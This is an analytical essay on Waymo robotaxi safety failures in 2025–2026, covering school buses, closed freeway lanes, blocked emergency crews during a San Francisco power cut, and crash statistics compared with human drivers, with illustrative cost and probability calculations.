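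Safety near a school also depends on how fast a car is going before it brakes. Under constant braking, the square of a car's speed falls in proportion to the distance it covers, so the distance in which this car slowed from 17 to 6 mph would have been enough to stop it from about 15.9 mph (√(17² − 6²)). If it had been going 15 mph and had braked equally hard from the same spot, it would have stopped before it reached her. A 15 mph school zone had ended about 40 feet before the point of impact.

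The car was within the speed limit, but a careful driver might have kept to 15 mph for another 40 feet, with children nearby and cars queuing. NHTSA is investigating whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given the school, the time of day and the children nearby (*Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026)). If Waymo had never required its cars to drive below the limit in such places, the collision would be partly due to a specification gap.

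### Whether Waymo should have stopped driving at bus times

Waymo argued that it should keep operating because its cars were already safer than human drivers. When announcing the recall, it said the November update had made them better than human drivers around school buses (Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025)). Peña repeated the claim in January, adding that none of the Austin incidents had involved a collision. Waymo also cites its low overall rate of crashes that injure pedestrians.

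Koopman replies that a good overall record does not excuse breaking a clear rule. He holds that a robotaxi should be at least as safe as a careful, competent human driver in every specific situation. He writes that Waymo chose "to gamble with children's lives" by carrying on after the early incidents. He argues that it should instead have treated stopped school buses as outside its operational design domain, the conditions in which it intends its system to work. It could have kept its cars away from known stops at the scheduled times, used the district's bus-tracking app, or put safety drivers back in the cars.

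Koopman also roughly compares Waymo with human drivers. Waymo had 24 violations with about 200 cars in Austin, or 12 per 100 cars, compared with about one per 100 for private cars. School Transportation News reports another estimate, of a 65-fold gap. Both comparisons are unfair to Waymo because a robotaxi is on the road for much more of the day than a private car. NHTSA's figures of two million miles a week and about 2,000 vehicles imply about 1,000 miles a week per car, perhaps four times the typical private car's mileage. Adjusting for mileage would shrink Koopman's twelvefold gap to about threefold, which would still contradict Waymo's claim. The adjustment is crude because it doesn't account for how often each kind of car meets a stopped bus.

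A reader of Koopman's second article asks whether worse behaviour in a few rare cases is worth accepting if robotaxis prevent many deaths overall. That would be a good argument against banning them. The district asked for much less than a ban. It wanted a pause during certain hours, although these added up to more than eight a day, not the hour and a half that Cummings called "not a heavy lift". A pause could do harm if people rode with human drivers instead and those drivers passed stopped buses more often. The disagreement therefore depends largely on the number of violations per encounter. In its December request, NHTSA asked how many times each Waymo car had encountered a stopped school bus, but Waymo, in its public defence, gives only "thousands" of encounters a week for the whole country.

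Waymo could have restricted its service without waiting for a better fix, as it did after the San Antonio flood. School buses are much easier to avoid than flash floods because they run on published timetables.

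## Waymo cars in closed freeway lanes, 2026

In 2026 Waymo twice took its robotaxis off freeways because some had driven into lanes that road crews had closed, though it declined to keep its cars off Austin's streets at school bus times. During the first freeway pause, it recalled 3,871 cars and updated their software. Four months after the update, three more cars drove into a closed lane.

Waymo's explanation of the spring incidents combines two kinds of failure. The software may have ranked the closure below other dangers on the freeway, which would be a specification gap if engineers set the ranking. It may also have failed to recognize the construction zone, which would be a competence gap. The November incidents show that the update did not solve the problem, but they leave it unclear which of these failures remained.

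### Thirteen entries on three days

In its recall report, Waymo lists 13 events:

| Date in 2026 | Place | Cars | How they entered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 April | Phoenix | 1 | Past ramp-closure signs |
| 19 April | Phoenix | 5 | Past ramp-closure signs |
| 18 May | San Francisco Bay Area | 7 | Between cones |

The Phoenix closures were planned, so Waymo could in principle have known about them in advance. After those events, it restricted freeway driving until it had improved its cars' awareness of closures. A month later, the Bay Area cars drove between the cones marking off a closed lane beside them. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day.

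ABC7 Los Angeles' *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone* (2026) probably describes one of the seven Bay Area entries. The passenger, Elliot Slade, was riding along Highway 101 in May when his taxi came to a construction zone with signs, lights and cones. The car first tried to merge into other lanes. Then, Slade said, it "went through the cones and then sped up straight away". A highway patrol car chased it, with shouts of "Stop Waymo", and the taxi eventually exited the freeway.

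The entries came in clusters because every car runs much the same software, so cars that pass the same closure tend to make the same mistake, like the two that hit the same towed pickup in Phoenix. Waymo does not give the number of separate closures, but the 13 entries might come from as few as three scenes that the software got wrong.

### How a car that detects the cones can still drive in

Waymo attributes the defect to the system "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards and/or failing to recognize" a construction zone. It says the Phoenix cars did not recognize the closure signs, so those six events look like failures of driving skill. The Bay Area events are harder to classify because Waymo says either or both causes could apply, and the seven cars may not all have failed in the same way.

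It may seem strange that a car could detect a row of cones and still drive between them. But a planner that compares costs, like the simplified one in the utility pole example, can do this if a penalty is wrong. Suppose a car is driving beside a closed lane when a truck on its other side starts to drift towards it. The car can stay in its lane and brake, or move through the cones into the closed lane, which looks empty. Let the cost of each choice be

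cost = (chance of collision × 10,000) + (chance the chosen lane is closed × *K*),

where *K* is the penalty for driving in a closed lane. All the numbers here are invented. If the planner puts the chance of a collision at 2% for staying and 0.1% for moving over, staying costs 200. Moving over costs 10 plus whatever the closure adds:

| Estimated chance that the lane is closed | Penalty *K* | Cost of moving over | Cheaper choice |
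|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 100 | 108 | Enter the closed lane |
| 98% | 1,000 | 990 | Stay |
| 10% | 1,000 | 110 | Enter the closed lane |

With a penalty of 100, the car enters even though the software rates a closure as almost certain. With a penalty of 1,000, it stays out if the software has recognized the closure and enters if the software has largely missed it. A passenger would experience the same manoeuvre each time the car entered, so a video can't show whether the penalty was too low or the software had largely missed the closure.

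Engineers can't solve this by making the penalty enormous. With a *K* of 100,000, even a 1% estimated chance that a lane is closed adds an expected penalty of 1,000 for using it. The car would then accept a 10% chance of hitting the truck rather than swerve past a cone that a road crew had left behind. Driving into a closed lane is sometimes the right choice, for example when the alternative is a near-certain crash, so the penalty has to be high but not unlimited.

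A planner can also underestimate the danger of the closed lane. At 65 mph a car covers about 290 metres in ten seconds, and planners usually forecast less than ten seconds ahead. If the road crew is working 600 metres beyond the first cones, the forecast won't include them, and the planner will rate the closed lane as the safest place on the freeway. Cones and signs warn of hazards that a driver can't see yet, so the planner has to penalize entering a closed lane even when it predicts no collision there.

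Slade's ride fits both parts of Waymo's explanation. The car's failed attempts to merge suggest that its software rated the traffic as too risky to enter, which would make it more likely to choose the empty lane behind the cones. Speeding up afterwards suggests that the software was treating that lane as open. It could also mean that Waymo had never given the car a rule to slow down in a closed lane, which would be another specification gap.

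If the priority was at fault, the planner put one safety requirement, avoiding other freeway hazards, above another, keeping out of closed areas, rather than trading safety for a quicker trip. The school bus recall involved a similar conflict, between staying put and getting out of a bus's way. On the freeway, the requirement that took priority was the one with immediate physical consequences, which is roughly what Yudkowsky's remark about reality hitting back would lead us to expect. But a badly chosen penalty would produce the same behaviour in a system that had learned nothing from experience.

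The Bay Area events could include safety-specific failures if some of the cars recognized the closure. But Waymo's recall report does not give the number of closed freeway lanes its cars correctly avoided, so it is unclear how reliably they avoided them in routine cases. The report also does not specify whether engineers set the faulty priority or a neural network learned it. The failure could be safety-specific only if a network learned that priority despite a correct instruction from the designers.

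### The remedy and the return to freeways

The recall covered every Waymo car that could drive on freeways without a human driver. In its first report, filed on 17 June, Waymo promised software improvements in general terms. In the amended report of 2 July, it said it had begun installing the update on 16 June and had it in every car by 29 June.

The update addressed both parts of the stated cause. It improved recognition of freeway construction zones, which would raise the estimated chance that the lane is closed in the example above. It also gave those zones higher priority over other hazards, which would raise *K*. In addition, it made cars slow down when they detect that they may be in a construction zone, and respond better to emergency vehicles there.

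Slowing down on suspicion alone is the kind of cautious default Millidge recommends for an uncertain system. It limits the harm if a car enters a closed lane by mistake, but the software must still register some uncertainty. Slowing on a freeway is also risky because the traffic behind may not expect it.

Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures better and to let remote assistance do more for a car that has entered one. Scott Moura, a transport researcher at Berkeley, told ABC7 that agencies doing highway construction already feed data into exchanges that connect to vehicles. Such data could have kept the Phoenix cars away from the closed ramps even if their cameras had missed every sign. It helps much less when a crew closes a lane at short notice or when a closure is recorded at the wrong location.

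Sources disagree about when freeway driving resumed. Waymo wrote in its amended report that it began resuming "freeway operations" on 25 June. But Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026) quotes a Waymo post of 29 July announcing that freeway routes were returning that day in Phoenix, with other cities to follow. *Waymos Get Kicked Off California Freeways Again After Viral Incident on I-280* (Barmann, 2026) also dates the return to late July and early August.

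Both dates are probably right. The June date most likely refers to driverless operation before Waymo reopened freeways to the public, and the July date to customer rides. An assessment of the repair should therefore start from late June, although the cars probably covered many more freeway miles after July. According to Gizmodo, Waymo said it was resuming freeway operations "including areas with construction".

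### Burlingame and the traffic break

On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an area closed for construction on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another Waymo tried to get past California Highway Patrol cars on Interstate 280.

The patrol was running a traffic break, slowing and holding traffic behind its cars while someone cleared debris from the road. In *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*, Potter describes the Waymo edging towards an opening near the patrol cars and hesitating, until a patrol car swerved into the gap and the Waymo settled back into the line of stopped traffic. Barmann describes the encounter more dramatically, with the Waymo trying to speed past in the fast lane and then to manoeuvre around the officer who swerved. In both accounts, officers had to physically block the car, so its stopping is not evidence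 that it understood the traffic break.

A traffic break is harder to interpret than a coned-off lane because nothing on the road marks the boundary. Drivers have to infer from the patrol cars' movements and position that they should stay behind. Software that detects only slow vehicles with a gap beside them may treat the scene as an ordinary chance to overtake, which would be a competence gap. If the software identified the police cars but Waymo had never specified what to do in a traffic break, the failure would be a specification gap. The June update probably would not have helped, because it improved the response to emergency vehicles only when a car detected that it might be in a construction zone.

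On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, barred Waymo from operating or testing them on the state's freeways. It called the freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" because cars kept entering active construction zones despite the corrections made after the May incidents. To return to the freeways, Waymo must provide evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations they are supposed to handle, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026).

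Waymo paused its freeway rides everywhere on the same day, including in Phoenix, Miami and Austin. ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026) reports that the company continued freeway testing with trained specialists behind the wheel. Its robotaxis kept running on surface streets.

Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents", according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. But about a week after the ban, it filed two more recalls, one again involving closed freeway lanes and the other involving cars that failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) puts the number of affected cars at 4,488.

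Waymo filed the closed-lane recall after its cars had entered closed lanes 11 times, and it did not yet have a final fix, according to Hale (2026) in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*. In the interim, Waymo kept the cars off freeways. It had apparently not restarted freeway rides by early December.

Nobody reported a collision or an injury in the November events. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* also lists no reported collisions or injuries for the new closed-lane recall as a whole. But 11 entries are too few to show that driving into a closed lane is fairly safe. Even if each entry had a 24% chance of ending in a crash, a run of 11 without one would happen about 5% of the time. The real risk is surely lower, but it also depends on where workers are standing.

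### Why the fix may have failed

Shah and colleagues test for capability by checking whether a little tuning makes a system do a task well. By that test, the evidence here is mixed. Waymo wrote and installed its update within about six weeks of the May events, but the problem returned. If the only fault had been a single penalty set too low, raising it should have fixed the problem. The recurrence makes a competence gap somewhat more likely, though Waymo may have raised the penalty too little for some kinds of traffic.

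Another possibility is that a later software release weakened the repair. The school bus defect arrived with a release that changed how cars predicted other road users' intentions, and a similar change could upset a priority that had worked in June. Bryan Reimer, an automated-vehicle researcher at MIT, makes a related point in *Waymo suspends driverless freeway rides nationwide after California ban* (Sataua, 2026). He says the software and vehicles change so often that Waymo's fleet-wide safety figures may include miles driven by a different system from the one now on the road.

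There is little sign that the update reduced entries into closed lanes. Waymo had reported 13 entries by June, so the 11 in the November recall presumably happened after the update. If so, cars entered closed lanes about 0.6 times a week from 25 June to 5 November, or 0.8 times a week counting from 29 July, when public freeway service resumed. The 13 earlier entries average about 0.5 a week over the half year of public freeway service before the May pause.

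This comparison is rough because the entries cluster, so one badly marked closure can add several at once. Waymo also hasn't published how many closures its cars passed in each period. If freeway mileage or the number of roadworks had tripled, the update could have prevented most entries and still left these totals. More cars and an additional freeway market, Austin, would have raised the totals, while the gradual return in July would have lowered them.

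The logs from Burlingame could settle much of this, because they should contain the software's estimate of whether the lane was closed, the paths it considered and how it scored each one. The cars' speed would also be informative, because the June update programmed them to slow down if they detected a possible construction zone. A car that slowed after passing the cones had probably recognized the closure by then, while one that carried on at full speed probably had not, unless the new rule failed.

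Waymo could also distinguish between the two explanations on a test track, without waiting for another incident. Engineers could close a lane with cones and put a slow vehicle in front of the car, giving it a reason to change lanes but no danger to avoid. They could then repeat the test with a truck drifting towards the car from the side opposite the closed lane. A car that stays behind the slow vehicle but enters the closed lane to avoid the truck has detected the closure but may be giving it too little weight. If the car drives through the cones just to overtake, it has probably missed the closure.

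## Robotaxis that block emergency crews or stop in traffic

Waymo cars have driven in closed freeway lanes, and robotaxis have also stopped where ambulances or fire engines needed to pass. The largest episode was on 20 December 2025, when a power cut knocked out traffic signals across much of San Francisco and many Waymo cars stopped in the road.

A stopped car is very unlikely to hit anyone, so these failures look like the reverse of what Soares expects, because the cars stay safe but fail to drive competently. That reading doesn't hold if delaying an ambulance counts as a safety failure. Either way, the main fault in San Francisco was probably a specification gap, because Waymo had designed its cars to wait for a human's answer and had not prepared for so many requests at once.

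### The pattern NHTSA described

In a letter dated 8 July 2026 to developers of driverless cars, NHTSA (2026) described "a clear pattern" of interference with police and other first responders over the previous several months. Cars had driven into active emergency scenes and blocked ambulances and firefighters. They had also failed to recognize and respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones.

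NHTSA gave no count beyond "multiple instances" and named no company. TNW's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference* argues that the details point to Waymo, which has the largest fleet. It cites a TechCrunch investigation that found at least six incidents through March in which first responders had to take control of a Waymo. In June, a police officer moved another Waymo that was blocking the way to a gas explosion.

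NHTSA called the problem a "functional insufficiency". In the engineering standard ISO 21448, this term covers both incomplete specifications and inadequate performance, so we can't tell from it whether the cars had a specification gap or a competence gap. NHTSA also denied that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases". San Francisco's fire department alone averages 507 calls a day, which supports this view.

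The agency told developers to make the problem a priority and said it would arrange meetings by the end of the month to hear their solutions. In its letter, the agency set a date only for the meetings, although TNW describes that date as a deadline for fixing the problem. The agency also mentioned its enforcement powers but didn't specify penalties. NHTSA has also begun work on performance standards for automated cars and on its first major safety guidance for their developers since 2017, according to its *Trump’s Transportation Department to AV Developers*.

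There is little public record of the companies' answers to the letter. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that a month earlier, Waymo had told CNN that these and other incidents were a tiny fraction of its millions of rides. As with school buses, a rate per encounter would be more informative.

San Francisco had complained for years about driverless cars stopping unexpectedly and impeding traffic. The city's transport and fire officials had documented dozens of cases before Waymo won approval for commercial service there in August 2023, according to Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*.

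### The power cut of December 2025

A fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area, according to a filing by Waymo (2026) to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi rides. The city gave its own account in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). Together they give this timeline:

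| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 p.m. | First reports of dark traffic signals |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the substation, find a Waymo blocking traffic and have to move it |
| 5:00 p.m. | Requests for remote assistance rise far above normal |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out; a disabled Waymo stops it on the way, and it arrives 40 minutes late |
| 5:43 p.m. | Dispatchers call Waymo about a car blocking a fire crew on Grant Avenue |
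| 5:53 p.m. | A dispatcher is still on hold about the Grant Avenue car |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its ride service |
| 6:00 to 8:00 p.m. | The city receives its largest number of reports about driverless cars |

Waymo's cars logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the regulator's definition of being unable to continue without outside help. More than 96% of them ended with the car driving on by itself. People had to retrieve the car in at least 63 cases, according to the county transport authority, SFCTA. SFCTA also writes that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but that is the number of stops, which averaged about two per car. Waymo says some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

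The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It believes the true number was higher, because its staff were too busy to record everything. Waymo knew of two cars that first responders had moved by hand, while the city had records of at least four.

Waymo attributes the stops to an evening surge in requests for help that its staff could not keep up with. That cannot explain the car at the substation, which was in the way more than two hours before the surge. That car may have stopped for another reason, such as the presence of the fire engines.

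### Why the cars asked for help

Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. The cars crossed more than 7,000 of them that Saturday, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But a car sometimes requests confirmation from remote assistance before crossing, and waits for an answer. Waymo introduced these checks as a precaution during its early deployment.

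One good reason for a check is that a signal that looks dark may be lit, with glare hiding the red light. Suppose that one signal in 1,000 is really dark, that the software always detects this, and that it also misreads one lit signal in 1,000 as dark. When it reports a dark signal, the chance that it is right is

0.001 / (0.001 + 0.999 × 0.001) ≈ 0.5.

At those odds the car should ask. In an area where 90% of the signals have lost power, the same report is right more than 99.9% of the time, and asking is nearly pointless. (The numbers are invented.) The car can account for this only if its software has information about the power cut.

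Waymo's main fix supplies that information by letting the company mark a region as blacked out, which reduces the number of requests. The company also gets an automatic alert when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, so it can respond sooner. These changes should help in another power cut, but they would do little after an earthquake that filled the streets with rubble, because the cars' requests would not be about dark signals. Marking a region also carries some risk near its edge, where signals still work and a car that misread a red light would be less likely to check.

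### How remote assistance gets overloaded

A small remote staff can normally serve a large fleet because cars rarely need help at the same moment. Suppose each of 829 cars needs an agent 1% of the time, independently of the others. On average about eight need one at once, and the number exceeds 20 less than one time in a thousand, so 20 agents are almost always enough. In a power cut, the cars all meet dark traffic signals at the same time, so their needs are no longer independent. If the share of cars needing an agent rises to 10%, about 83 need one at once, and about three-quarters of them have to wait.

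Waiting cars can then cause more requests by blocking other cars. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith, who researches the law of automated driving, notes that some of the robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking each other. To clear such a jam, agents may have to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the company handles every car separately. Smith suspects that a poor system for sorting and assigning requests can cause far longer delays than a staff shortage alone.

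Waymo's figures give his suspicion some support. The company has about 70 remote assistants in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines, according to The Voice of San Francisco. If all 7,000 crossings had required a check, spread evenly from noon to 11 p.m., the assistants would have received about 11 requests a minute. Seventy people could keep up if each request took less than about six minutes, which seems ample for looking at a traffic signal. But the requests came in a surge, the assistants also served other cities, and some may have been off duty. Waymo declined to tell city legislators how many remote staff it has per car.

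The telephone line for first responders failed at the same time. The city's dispatchers called it 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. One dispatcher stayed on the line for 53 minutes. There had been a warning in June 2025, when dispatchers called five times during another emergency and Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text message.

Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the episode looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure, and that Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars began having trouble. Missy Cummings argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that the federal government should regulate remote operations and make sure they have a backup. Extra agents would not help, though, if the cars lost contact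 altogether. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also knocked out cellular networks. Waymo, however, attributes the delays to the backlog of requests.

### What a stopped car costs

Stopping is an easy way for a robotaxi to avoid collisions. On a city street, the drivers behind usually have time to brake, and the car can stay where it is while understanding very little of the scene. But a stopped car causes problems, mostly for other people, and these get worse the longer it stays there.

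Suppose, for illustration, that an emergency vehicle needs a particular lane once every ten hours on average. A car that stops there for two minutes will get in the way about once in 300 stops. If 60 cars each stop in such a lane for 40 minutes, they will get in the way about four times in total. Emergency vehicles also need lanes more often in an emergency, so the fallback of stopping became more harmful during the power cut, just as more cars were using it. That day, San Francisco's 911 operators received 43% more calls than usual, and the fire department's calls rose by 58%.

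Moving the car also takes the crew's time. Firefighters first try to direct it with hand signals, then try to reach the company through the car's speaker or microphone. If the company cannot move the car remotely, it may release the controls so a firefighter can drive it away.

A car could cause less disruption by pulling over while it waits. That fallback did terrible harm when a woman was underneath Cruise's car, but it would usually be better than sitting in an intersection. Smith wants SAE to set a minimum standard for what counts as a "minimal risk condition". He says a car that pauses in an active traffic lane, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs in SAE's Level 3, in which a human must be ready to take over on request. Waymo's cars are supposed to be Level 4, in which the system handles the fallback itself.

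### Did skill or safety fail first?

If safety means avoiding collisions, the stopped cars stayed safe but could no longer make progress. The statistics Waymo prefers define safety this way. At a city hearing in March 2026, the company said its cars had 88% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse in San Francisco than human drivers. That figure would not include a patient who died because a robotaxi delayed an ambulance.

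If safety also includes yielding to emergency vehicles, skill and safety failed together, because a stopped car cannot get out of the way. Under either definition, the cars did not drive skilfully while neglecting safety, so the power cut is poor evidence that safety generalizes less well than skill.

The cars also probably had the skill to cross. They had detected the dark signals, and the fleet crossed thousands of them. They stopped because of a gap in their specification. Waymo had ranked the risk of crossing wrongly above the harm of blocking the road, apparently without a time limit after which a waiting car should clear the lane. Koopman is right that Waymo managed the evening badly, but the rule to wait was part of the cars' design.

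The episode also complicates Millidge's advice that a system in doubt should assume the worst. One car doing this at a dark intersection delays other drivers by a minute or two, but hundreds doing it on the same evening create an emergency.

### Through the police tape

Cars that drive into emergency scenes are better evidence than stopped cars on whether safety can fail while driving skill remains, because they are still driving. On the night of 20 November 2026, a Waymo in Phoenix crossed police tape into a blocked intersection (Christiansen, *Video shows Waymo car cross police tape in Phoenix*, 2026). The intersection was an active crash scene, and an officer had to call Waymo's support staff, who guided the car out remotely (FOX 10 Phoenix, *Waymo drives through police scene*, 2026).

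A planner that scores objects by the damage they would do in a collision is poorly suited to police tape. Waymo's software gave a utility pole too low a score, but a low score for tape would be correct, since driving through it does almost no damage. Drivers stop at tape because it tells them not to enter. Breaking it, like passing a stopped school bus, brings no physical feedback, so Yudkowsky's remark also applies.

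Without the car's log, we can't tell whether the software failed to recognize the tape as a barrier, which would be a gap in driving skill, or recognized it and drove on, which might be a failure specific to safety.

### New rules in Texas and California

In March 2026, a Waymo blocked an ambulance after a gunman killed three people outside a bar in Austin, according to *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles*. Texas has since tightened its rules, so operators need a licence and an emergency response plan, and the state will oversee their fleets more closely (EMS1, *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents*, 2026).

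In California, companies had no duty to send help to the scene when their cars caused an obstruction (Conklin, *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities*, 2026). A law signed on 30 September 2026 will change that. It guarantees first responders an on-site contact and requires companies to tell local authorities where their cars are during a system-wide failure (Senator Cortese's office, *Senator Cortese’s SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*). Fines of up to $10,000 will apply when a car obstructs emergency crews for more than 30 minutes (IBTimes UK, *California Robotaxi Law 2028*, 2026). Such a fine might have applied to the car that delayed the ambulance by 40 minutes, but it would not apply to a 20-minute blockage, which can also be deadly.

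Under another set of California rules, which took effect on 1 July 2026, first responders can send companies a digital boundary around an emergency, and any robotaxi inside it must leave or detour within two minutes, according to FOX 11 Los Angeles' *California's 'robotaxi crackdown'*. San Francisco had tried something similar during the power cut. It messaged companies at 5:32 and 5:37 p.m. to avoid the area of the Grant Avenue fire, but a Waymo still blocked the street. A boundary will work better than those messages only if the cars inside it can leave without waiting for a remote agent.

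## What crash and disengagement records can show

Waymo's robotaxis have blocked ambulances, passed stopped school buses and driven into closed freeway lanes, yet they crash far less often than human drivers. Hardly any of those failures caused a collision, so they barely affect the crash rate.

The crash statistics are good evidence that Waymo's cars avoid collisions in common situations. They provide very little evidence about any one rare situation, and California's reports on test drives add only a little more. Measuring the failure rate in a rare situation requires knowing how many times the cars encountered it, and companies almost never publish that number.

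### Waymo's record through June 2026

Waymo's public data page covers the 271.3 million miles its cars had driven without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It compares the number of crashes they had, regardless of fault, with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance on surface streets in the same areas. Waymo had 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone, 82% fewer that deployed an airbag, and 95% fewer that caused serious injury or death.

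The 95% figure is based on only three Waymo crashes. Human drivers would have had about 58 crashes that serious, and Waymo had 55 fewer. With a count of three, the standard 95% interval for the long-run average is 0.6 to 8.8, so the true reduction could be anywhere from 85% to 99%. The figure for all injury crashes is more precise because it is based on about 183 crashes, where human drivers would have had 1,024. The same calculation puts that reduction between 79% and 85%.

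Waymo also sorts the injury crashes by type:

| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front of one vehicle into rear of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Sideways contact between vehicles | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
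| Secondary (after an earlier crash) | 55 | 23 | −59% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | −82% |

Waymo's cars have almost eliminated single-vehicle injury crashes, which depend most on the car's own driving. Front-to-rear crashes fell by only half and now make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. In most of them, another driver probably hit the Waymo. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an independent study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), counted 13 two-vehicle crashes in which another vehicle rear-ended a driverless Waymo and two in which the Waymo rear-ended another vehicle.

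### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

The human crash counts come from state police records. Waymo divides them by official mileage estimates for the counties where it operates, and leaves out freeways and vehicles other than passenger cars. It then makes three main adjustments.

The first adjustment is for location. Dense districts have more crashes per mile, so Waymo weights each district's human crash rate by the share of Waymo's miles driven there.

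The second correction is for unreported crashes. Companies must report every injury crash involving an automated car, but human drivers fail to report about 32% of theirs, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to compensate. Without this correction, the 82% reduction would be about 74%. Waymo makes no such correction for serious injuries or airbags, so those comparisons probably make its cars look slightly worse than they are.

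The third concerns whether to count crashes or crashed vehicles. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. Waymo counts crashed vehicles for both its own cars and human drivers. Comparing its crashed vehicles with a count of human crashes would make its cars look nearly twice as bad as they are.

Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo published the method and the breakdown into crash types in a peer-reviewed journal. Their paper, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covered 56.7 million miles.

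The benchmark does not adjust for time of day, because the official mileage figures are annual averages. Crash rates are generally higher late at night. In the IIHS sample, 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes, which suggests that Waymo does more of its driving at night. If so, the lack of adjustment also biases the comparison against Waymo.

### Critics and an independent check

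Waymo employees wrote much of this research, as Gizmodo's *Maybe we should pump the brakes on the idea that robotaxis are safer* points out. Waymo replied that the papers had passed peer review and that researchers can get the raw data. In The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers*, Timothy Lee of Understanding AI said he could think of nothing obvious missing from the crash data Waymo releases, but agreed that it would be better if outsiders did more of the analysis.

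The IIHS study is an outside analysis, but it depends on Waymo's own mileage figures. Teoh and colleagues read the reports of 977 incidents that companies had filed with NHTSA from July 2021 to December 2024. They dropped about a quarter, mostly because the automation was off, the car was not on a public road, or the incident did not count as a crash. They judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22% of the rest to the police. Of these, 64 were crashes of Waymo's driverless cars in 50 million miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same urban areas (95% interval, 60% to 75%). The rate of injury crashes was 81% lower.

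This nearly matches Waymo's 82%, but the agreement is partly coincidental because the two benchmarks are very different. Waymo estimates that human drivers in San Francisco are involved in 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS figure is 1.27. Waymo adds unreported crashes and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. Teoh and colleagues do neither, and their San Francisco area includes Oakland and other surrounding places. They also leave out Waymo crashes too minor for anyone to report, so their rate for Waymo is lower too.

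The comparison between the two studies that is least favorable to Waymo sets its own count of injury crashes (0.67 per million miles) against the IIHS rate for human drivers (1.49). Waymo's rate is still about 55% lower. The percentage depends heavily on the benchmark, but it is hard to find a reasonable one by which Waymo's cars do worse than average drivers.

Some IIHS results are less favorable to Waymo. In San Francisco, police-reportable crashes were only 35% lower. Waymo's rate of crashes with cyclists was 19% above the human rate, but this estimate is based on three crashes, and its interval runs from 62% below the human rate to 3.7 times that rate. Waymo's newer figures, which cover more than five times the mileage, show a clear reduction in crashes with cyclists.

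Empty cars also lower the injury figures, because they have fewer people to hurt. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, compared driverless cars' crashes, from all companies, with human drivers' crashes of similar severity. Someone was injured in 28% of the driverless crashes and 66% of the human ones. Among driverless cars with people aboard, the figure was 44%, so empty cars explain about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that its reduction in airbag crashes is about as large as its reduction in injury crashes, which is a good answer for the overall comparison.

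Gizmodo also objects that Waymo drove the vast majority of its miles in cities, while people do about a quarter of their driving on highways and freeways. This doesn't bias the comparison, since the benchmark leaves out freeways too. But we can't use the figures to judge how safe Waymo is on freeways, where it has twice paused its service.

Bryan Reimer's objection that the software keeps changing is partly valid, because a new release could introduce a serious defect in one rare situation without visibly changing average crash rates. But more than 80% of the miles date from after 2024, so the record mostly describes fairly recent software. The estimate has also been stable, as Jang notes that Waymo's team had already found an 80% reduction in injury crashes after 7.1 million miles.

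Teoh and colleagues write that a crash rate below the human average does not make a service "safe", because that average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. Reimer told Sataua that robotaxis would have to be "magnitudes safer" than people to expand.

Waymo's results also do not apply to its competitors. Other companies do not share their mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates (Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026)). Crash rates can differ greatly between companies. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024), which used early mileage that Waymo and Cruise reported in San Francisco, found a higher crash rate for Cruise's driverless cars than for Waymo's.

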